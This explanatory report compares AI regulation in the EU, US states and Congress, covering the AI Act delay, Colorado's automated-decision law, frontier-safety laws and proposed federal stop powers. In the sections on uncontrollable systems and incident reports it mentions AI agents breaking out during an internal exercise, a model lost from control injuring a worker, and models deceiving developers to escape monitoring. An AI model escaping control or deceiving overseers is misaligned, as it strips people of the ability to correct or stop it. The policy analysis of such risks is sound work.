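The Omnibus didn't suspend the AI Act's existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Most of the transparency duties also began on time in August 2026. One requires providers to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so software can detect them. The Commission wanted to give older systems until February 2027 to comply, but Parliament and the Council allowed them only until December 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*).

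The new ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), bars providers from selling systems intended to make such material. They also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless the generator has reasonable safeguards, which might include filters, training the model to refuse such requests, or a way to report abuse. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make this material deliberately.

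Parliament and the Council postponed some duties but also strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect companies' premises and issue fines, and it can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for companies that refuse to cooperate.

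### The defence of a limited delay

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, steered the bill through Parliament. Their committees adopted a joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The report accepted a delay, but with fixed dates, a grace period of only three months for marking generated content, and continued registration of systems that a provider has judged not to be high-risk. It also called for the ban on sexual images. The final law includes all of these in some form, though the grace period became four months.

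A delay limited in this way can be defended as a way to make the rules work. The high-risk duties protect a job applicant only if the supplier knows what to test and an authority can check. If these duties had begun in August 2026, national authorities would have had to interpret the same general phrases without common standards, and some authorities weren't yet in place. A careful hospital might have stopped using a helpful system for fear of breaking the law, and a careless supplier could have documented only tests it had made up itself. If the standards arrive in time, both will have the same requirements with much clearer instructions. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timetable reasonable.

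This defence depends on whether lawmakers and officials use the extra time well. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act fits with product safety law. A template for monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, just three months before the duties start for listed uses. Only one standard was out by October 2026, so a further request for delay is plausible, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare.

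Some critics think better standards would not solve the main problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will know in 2027 how to meet requirements that are still excessive. That would be a reason to amend the requirements, and a delay helps with that only if lawmakers use it to amend them.

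### BEUC's objections

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, welcomed the ban on sexual images but opposed much of the rest. Its most direct objection is that protection comes later. According to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), companies that use AI in hiring, credit scoring or insurance won't have to prove their systems are safe until December 2027. In the meantime, people keep their rights under data protection and discrimination law, and EU product liability will help some people injured by defective products. But until that date, people can't rely on the high-risk duties, such as human oversight, to stop a biased system from rejecting them.

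For some systems, the delay could last indefinitely. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider significantly changes their design. The Omnibus clarifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can sell more of the same type and model under the exemption. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply. Under the old timetable, it would have missed the exemption by 15 months. Many providers will lose the exemption because they regularly rebuild their software, but the rule also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

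BEUC also objects to lawmakers moving machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. An amendment made at short notice placed AI in machinery under the separate Machinery Regulation instead, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. BEUC argues that the machinery rules weren't designed with AI in mind and could leave gaps. The Omnibus partly addresses this objection by requiring the Commission to add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with a consistent level of protection, by 2 August 2028. That is also the new date for other products, so machinery should face no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline.

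The Commission will make those additions by delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament and the Council can authorise the Commission to supplement a law, or amend its non-essential parts, through these acts instead of passing a new law themselves. Under the AI Act, they have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Blocking a delegated act takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. If neither objects, the act becomes law without a vote in favour. Either institution can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but that doesn't undo acts already in force.

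BEUC's remaining objection is to a different use of this power. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where it will limit the AI Act's duties for medical devices, toys and certain other products. It may limit a duty only where the law for that product gives equal or better protection, and only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall. For instance, if the rules on medical devices already required the same risk management as the AI Act, the Commission could spare manufacturers from doing it twice, but it would have to keep the AI Act's check for biased data if those rules had no comparable one.

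BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) warns that such acts could undermine current safeguards and lead to further deregulation. The legal conditions make a wholesale exemption difficult, and the power doesn't extend to listed uses such as hiring and credit. But the Commission is the first to judge what counts as equal protection, and a consumer group that disagrees must persuade one of the two institutions to object within months. The Commission's judgment could also become outdated if lawmakers later weakened the product rules it relied on. The Standing Committee of European Doctors has raised a related fear that revisions of the Medical Devices Regulation could make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable.

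### American and South Korean alternatives

The European Parliament and the Council postponed duties they had written themselves, to dates set in the law. The suspension that the US House passed in 2025 tried to block laws that the states had written, without replacing them. Someone can consistently support the European delay and oppose the US suspension, because European voters can hold the same institutions responsible for both the rules and the delay. A Californian who wanted to keep a state AI law would have had to persuade a Congress in which most members represent other states.

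The contrast is weaker for a member state that wants to act during the delay, because the EU's delay also restricts national governments. The AI Act generally prevents them from adding their own restrictions on the development, sale and use of AI, although it lets them give workers stronger protection. A country that considers December 2027 too late for credit scoring therefore has limited freedom to impose similar duties sooner.

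South Korea chose a third design. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, which are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Companies have had legal duties from the first day, including labelling AI-generated content, and officials can see where the rules cause trouble before they fine anyone. But a company willing to break the law gains a temporary advantage over one that pays to comply.

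The EU had used a similar method for general-purpose models. Their providers' duties began in August 2025, but the power to fine them began only a year later. Using the method for high-risk systems would have given people some protection starting in August 2026, at least where companies obey the law without the threat of a fine. It would have helped less with products that need an outside certificate, because a manufacturer without one would still have been unable to sell its product legally, even if nobody could fine it.

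## The case for consumer and citizen safeguards

Supporters of safeguards argue that AI already affects people's money, work and health, so the companies that make and use it should have enforceable duties now. BEUC opposed much of the European delay for this reason. In the United States, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress and many state attorneys general have made the same argument against suspending state laws.

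The attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025, while House Republicans were considering adding a suspension to the defence bill. According to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, the signatories came from both parties and urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill. They worried about sophisticated scams, "delusional" AI output that endangers people's mental health, and AI tools that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways". They also warned that broad preemption could prevent states from responding quickly to new risks. Attorneys general had an interest in protecting their own power to enforce state law, but they also receive the public's complaints about fraud, which gives some weight to their account of present harms.

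In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) writes that the Center for American Progress instead wants Congress to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, set rules for other risky uses and pass a comprehensive privacy law, while letting states go further. Alvarez regards state laws as experiments that Congress could copy if they work. Utah has tried a light approach that lets companies test products under supervision, while Colorado and California have passed broader rules. But by her own account, few state protections had taken effect by November 2025, so Congress had few results to learn from.

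A company that sells nationwide has to comply with all these state laws at once. Alvarez replies that the industry helped create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have set a single standard. Representative Obernolte blames state legislators for the failure of those bills, and both groups may have contributed.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and have a different reason for working on protections now. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a better way to test those drugs. Two of the three had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal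 Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which rejects treating AI as a separate species.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, much depends on institutions such as courts, hospitals and regulators, which they consider a source of stability but in need of serious reform. They want a range of defences against AI's risks, of which aligning the models is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to limit the damage when an AI system fails or someone misuses it, the most neglected. For example, a bank that phones its customers before making an unusual transfer is harder to rob with a cloned voice, whichever model produced the voice. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on keeping AI away from people who would misuse it.

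Kapoor and colleagues' argument doesn't support every safeguard. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. Illinois's ban on AI therapy could fit either description, since it protects patients from dangerous advice and therapists from competition. To justify such a ban by their reasoning, a legislature would also have to consider people who can't get a human therapist.

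### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado's experience shows that a broad safeguard can be hard to put into force. Governor Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, despite what he called "reservations". It was due to start in February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, but legislators moved the date to 30 June. After xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case, a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while the litigation continued, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators passed a replacement on 9 May and Polis signed it five days later, so the 2024 law never applied to anyone. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead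 of his time.

Colorado's replacement law drops most of the duties that would have applied before a decision. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that companies no longer have a specific duty of care to avoid discrimination by their software, and that those using it need not run a risk management programme or assess its effects. Companies also no longer have to report to the attorney general. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes what remains as disclosures, explanations after a bad outcome, rights to correct data, and human review.

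The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The software's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it, but the law can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Companies of any size can fall under the law, but there are large exemptions. Most health care providers and health insurers that follow federal medical privacy law are exempt except as employers, and other insurers can comply by following the state's separate insurance rules.

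Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay even the new law. EPIC thought the repeal might have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions the company was challenging. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to start on time.

### One refused loan

Suppose a nurse in Pueblo, Colorado, applies for a $20,000 car loan in March 2027. The lender's software gives her a low score, mainly because her file lists an unpaid debt of another woman with the same name, and the lender turns her down. Some safeguards would help her, each at a different stage, and others would not help her at all.

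A ban takes effect before anyone applies for a loan. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, which includes penalising people for their behaviour in an unrelated part of life, so a European lender probably couldn't lower an applicant's score because of the people she associates with. Alvarez notes that in the United States, New Hampshire and Oregon have barred the police from using faces or other physical traits to identify people in public in real time without a warrant. Bans are relatively easy to understand and enforce, but they suit only practices that lawmakers want nobody to use. Credit scoring isn't one of them, so a ban would do nothing about the nurse's false debt.

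An assessment before use might have caught the error. If the lender had tested the software on old applications, it could have found that the software mixes up people with common names, or that it rejects one ethnic group more often than another with similar finances. Such a test can protect people who never learn that software played a part in their rejection. Colorado has dropped its requirement for such assessments. The EU will require banks to assess how credit scoring affects people's fundamental rights, but only from December 2027.

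Before using the software, the Colorado lender must give notice of this and explain how to get more information. A prominent notice on the page where the nurse applies is enough. The notice lets her look for another lender, but she has little real choice if other lenders all use similar software.

The explanation is more useful. Within 30 days of refusing the nurse, the lender must describe the decision in plain language, including the part the software played. It must also give her a simple way to find out which system it used, who developed it, and the types and sources of personal data that went into it. Federal credit law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, so Colorado mostly adds information about the software and the origin of the data. A lender can send a single notice if it meets both sets of requirements. It may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the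 nurse when it does. In her case the source of the data matters most, because it leads her to the other woman's debt.

She can then have the debt removed from the data. The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software had drawn a bad conclusion about her from accurate facts, correction would not help.

She needs human review for that. Colorado requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the available evidence and "does not default to the system output". A reviewer who sees the nurse's payslips and corrected record may well approve the loan. But the lender must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It could argue that a review costs too much for a $20,000 loan, though this argument would be stronger for a $500 loan.

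California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, give people a stronger right but cover fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business must usually let people either opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can change the result. The rules cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment, and only businesses that exceed certain size thresholds or earn most of their revenue from personal data. They don't apply if an employee with the authority to change the result properly reviews each case, whereas Colorado's law still applies if the software's output had a real effect on the outcome.

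If the Colorado lender ignores the nurse's requests, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the new law, which only the attorney general may enforce. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. None of this compensates the nurse if she has taken a more expensive loan elsewhere in the meantime.

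She keeps her rights under other laws. If the software had rejected her because of her ethnicity rather than the false debt, she could sue both the lender and the software's developer under the state's discrimination law. The court would divide the fault according to what each had done, but the developer would be liable only if the lender had used the software as intended or advertised. The new law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other. This could matter in practice, because software suppliers have been hard to sue.

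Her complaint might also reveal that the same fault affected thousands of others. Under an incident reporting rule, the company that found the fault would have to tell a regulator without waiting for complaints. The EU's high-risk rules will require providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Colorado's 2024 law also relied on reports to the attorney general, but its replacement doesn't.

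### Children, chatbots and schools

The nurse's rights depend on her noticing a decision and objecting to it. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night may see nothing to object to, so rules to protect minors have to require the company to act first. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a social relationship with the user. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. For users of any age, the company must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

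Unlike Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 243 lets people sue for their injuries, so families don't depend on an attorney general to act. They can claim $1,000 per violation if their actual losses are smaller. But the extra protections apply only where the company knows the user's age. A stricter rule would require it to find out, which could mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults as well. A reminder every three hours is also easy to dismiss, and probably protects users much less than the duty to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Colorado passed its own chatbot law in 2026, and its attorney general is writing the rules for that law and for automated decisions together.

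Schools can act more directly by restricting students' use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The two largest US school districts announced such restrictions in September 2026. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

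These halts are safeguards because they protect a particular group while AI stays in use everywhere else. A district can act without waiting for Congress or a state legislature and can reverse a mistake quickly, and parents who disagree know which school board to complain to. But a school rule doesn't cover the phone a child uses at home, and a student who would have learned more with an AI tutor loses that help. A district could reduce this loss by readmitting individual products as teachers find good uses for them. Kapoor and colleagues' complaint about protecting the status quo would apply to a ban that continued regardless of what teachers found.

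### Two laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would not help the nurse. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws concern bias, discrimination or deception. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, deals with catastrophic harm instead. Conversely, Colorado's law has no rule against a model that can help build a weapon. A state that has passed only one kind of law therefore lacks the protection of the other.

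| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mistaken or unfair decisions about a person | Catastrophe caused by a frontier model | Catastrophe caused by a frontier model |
| Who has duties | Developers and users of decision software | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
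| Main duties | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish safety protocols and report incidents |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, under consumer protection law | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
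| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects its models from theft. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on safety and report a serious danger, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following the practices it describes.

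New York ended up with a similar law. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

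The RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 by setting a much shorter deadline for incident reports and creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that this office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports. A developer might then file one report instead of two. This would partly address the complaint about fifty sets of rules while keeping each state's reporting requirement in place.

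The amended RAISE Act places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold taken from SB 53 that replaced a test based on computing power. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a model as capable as its competitors' and have lighter duties. For a company just above the threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a developer that expects to gain much more by releasing a model early.

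### Safeguards as paperwork

A common objection is that companies will fill in the forms without changing their practices. Some supporters of safeguards share this worry. In October 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay welcomed Colorado's draft rules as a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for causing harm.

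Businesses, by contrast, complain that the duties are too demanding and too sudden. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups were among those that asked Colorado for changes, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time before the rules take effect. The attorney general's office responded that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define an egregious violation. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and for a published estimate of what compliance will cost.

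The request for an estimate is reasonable, since nobody can judge whether a notice is worth its cost without one. But a year's wait would be another suspension, after the state had already delayed its rules and then replaced them with narrower ones. The attorney general's statement may also worry consumers, because a lender that carelessly loses the nurse's request for a review has done nothing egregious or intentional.

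A duty is more than paperwork if it can change the result. A notice rarely does so by itself, but correction and human review can turn a refusal into a loan if the reviewers do their job. Colorado requires companies to keep records of their compliance for at least three years, which the attorney general can check. If those records showed that a lender's reviewers had upheld 9,990 of 10,000 refusals, investigators would have good reason to ask whether anyone had read the files.

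Safeguards require someone to check compliance, however. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, but this is very little for supervising decisions on jobs, homes and credit across a state. The small budget supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument that protection depends on the condition of institutions as well as the wording of a law. Allowing people to sue would reduce reliance on one small office, but it would also expose companies to more weak claims.

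SB 53 has a different weakness, which is that developers write their own frameworks and face penalties for breaking them, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise as little as possible. Illinois legislators voted to require independent auditors, who could reveal that a company had broken its promises. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own policies, they can't make up for weak policies. To prevent weak policies, a legislature or regulator would have to set minimum standards for what frameworks must contain.

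### A system nobody can control

Supporters of a pause make the more basic objection that safeguards work only if people can still correct or switch off a system that goes wrong. A right to human review would be useless against a group of agents that had taken over much of the internet. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires official approval before a company trains or releases a frontier model, and under both laws, the period for reporting an incident starts only once the developer knows it has happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have led it to discover the break-in sooner.

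The objection is correct about current state laws, but lawmakers could write stronger safeguards. Amodei's proposal to let the government block a dangerous release and the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply before a system reached the public. Such a safeguard includes the power to halt a particular model while other developers continue their work. It would still depend on tests that can detect a dangerous model, and many supporters of a pause doubt that such tests exist.

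Kapoor and colleagues question the premise that AI is about to escape human control. They consider slowing the growth of AI's capabilities too narrow a defence, and criticise people who assume that a superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a widening gap between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected frontier agents' papers. Models are improving quickly, so this result may not hold for long, and the three researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly. The result also has little bearing on hacking, where an agent can cause great damage without being able to do original research.

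Resilience would help against both criminals and escaped agents. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its network fails is better protected against either. Nobody knows whether such measures would be enough against a system that could plan around them. Incident reports could at least show how often developers lose control of their models and how serious the failures are becoming, but they would cover only the failures that developers notice.

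## Federal bills that join safeguards to limits on state law

Some members of Congress want national safeguards for frontier AI and are willing to limit what states may add in return. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first detailed proposal of this kind, a 269-page discussion draft they wrote called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 suspension of state AI laws, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted stronger oversight of AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls their draft a true compromise and says that everyone therefore hates it.

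### What each side gets

A bill that imposes federal duties on companies would give them a single set of rules without the gap that the 2025 suspension of state laws would have left. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the Republican sponsors of one such bill stress that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state laws.

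People who want safeguards would gain a regulator with more money, staff and legal power than any state. Bullock's main example is auditing. Under Illinois's SB 315, frontier developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. The law gives no agency explicit power to write rules against this. Under the June draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoked the licences of auditors who broke them. Federal rules could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices.

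Despite this, Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good, because for three years it would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft might also have displaced state chatbot laws that required companies to train their models differently, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

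In July the sponsors narrowed the clause. Their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit or incident reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The earlier clause was a broad but temporary suspension, whereas the July limit has no end date.

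### The proposals compared

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report on new models and on incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough, which goes further than checking whether it keeps its own commitments.

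Two other proposals exist only in outline. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes from Reuters' reporting. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their plan for a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act the same day.

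| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (reported in September) | SAFE AI Act outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties in two steps | Developers of the most capable models | Frontier developers |
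| Main duties | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, audits every six months | Framework that meets federal minimums, reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours, audits and licensed assessors | Duty of care: design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe | Safety framework, incident reports, transparency and outside checks |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day; federal attorney general and state ones who opt in | No penalties reported | Civil penalties |
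| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary may halt development, release or internal use | Government may block a release; the company may go to court | Emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger |
| Effect on state law | Three-year ceiling on laws about model development | Permanent ceiling in three areas of catastrophic risk | Overrides state AI laws | Floor |
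| Status | Draft; sponsors reworked its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act | Sent to two House committees on 23 July | Under negotiation, with no published text in September | Outline, with bill text to follow |

### A state that wants faster incident reports

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that it lost control of a model over the weekend and that the model caused an accident that injured a worker, though nobody is still in danger. New York's RAISE Act would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the June draft were law, the developer could wait until 16 March, and New York could not enforce its own deadline until the draft's three-year limit on state law ended. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to the federal government by Thursday, so New York's deadline would effectively become national. It would also replace California's rule with a federal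 deadline 12 days shorter.

If several such escapes led New York to want reports within 24 hours, the FRONTIER Act would prevent the state from requiring them unless Congress changed the law. The SAFE AI Act would let New York require them whatever the federal deadline was. The Senate draft would override state laws, but its effect on this requirement would depend on wording the negotiators had not published.

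A federal ceiling on state law also limits what counts as a reportable incident. The state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft did not. New York would have lost its right to be told about some of the most worrying cases. The FRONTIER Act covers such deception if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also covers any loss of control, while the state laws cover loss of control only if it causes harm.

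Under the FRONTIER Act, New York could still help enforce the federal reporting rule but could not make it stricter. Its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers who failed to file them, although a state suit would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

The argument for a ceiling is that it would spare a company that has just lost control of a model from filling in several forms with different definitions during the emergency. That burden is small, because states can accept a copy of the federal report, as New York's law already allows. A ceiling would spare companies a much larger burden if states imposed conflicting requirements on how to train a model.

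The FRONTIER Act's timing is harder to defend. The bill gives no separate start date for its limits on state law, so they would apply as soon as it became law. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its incident-reporting system, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. New York could therefore lose its 72-hour rule months before the federal system was ready. The clause limiting state law refers to "new substantive obligations", which might be read to spare existing laws. However, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

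### Stopping one model

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Bullock writes, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He doesn't say whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Congress could instead define when the government may stop a model and how a company can challenge the decision.

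The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophe is close to California's. After the Secretary issued a provisional order, the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have up to 30 days to rule and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse no later than 45 days after it was issued.

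To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

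Such an order is a very narrow pause. It would stop one developer's work on a particular model, its modified versions, and later models trained largely on its outputs, while the rest of the industry continued under the ordinary safeguards. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop every developer of advanced systems at once. The main difference is the burden of proof, since the FRONTIER Act lets development continue unless the government can show danger, whereas the ban stops it until the government is satisfied.

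Supporters of a broad pause can object that waiting until a catastrophe is "impending" may leave too little time to act. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by covering development and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal exercise, so a power only to block releases, like the one reported in the Senate draft, would not have applied to them.

Officials would still need to learn of the danger. An outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would need an assessor, so a smaller company could train a dangerous model without an outside assessment.

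The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That alone might persuade an AI company to accept a stop power, since a known procedure with a right to a hearing is less disruptive than another sudden order. But while a provisional order was in force, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it, so a company could lose weeks of business to a mistaken order before a judge considered the evidence. The Secretary would have to send Congress every order within three days, which offers some protection against political misuse but would not help a company much in the meantime.

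### Objections to the bargain

Safety groups objected most to the June draft's limits on state law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted any national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to doing that than the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called the act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she still wanted changes.

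Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, agrees that the new version is better, but in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* it criticises the bill for preempting state safeguards and for lacking a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, report a safety incident confidentially, but it wouldn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. California's whistleblower protections might survive, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas closed to the states.

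A ceiling also makes the public depend on the federal agency that replaces the states. Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If his department wrote weak rules and never issued a stop order, New Yorkers would have less protection than they do now. Bullock replies that the Trump administration may become more willing to use such powers as it sees more evidence of national security risks. That is a good argument for creating federal powers early, but it doesn't explain why states should have to wait.

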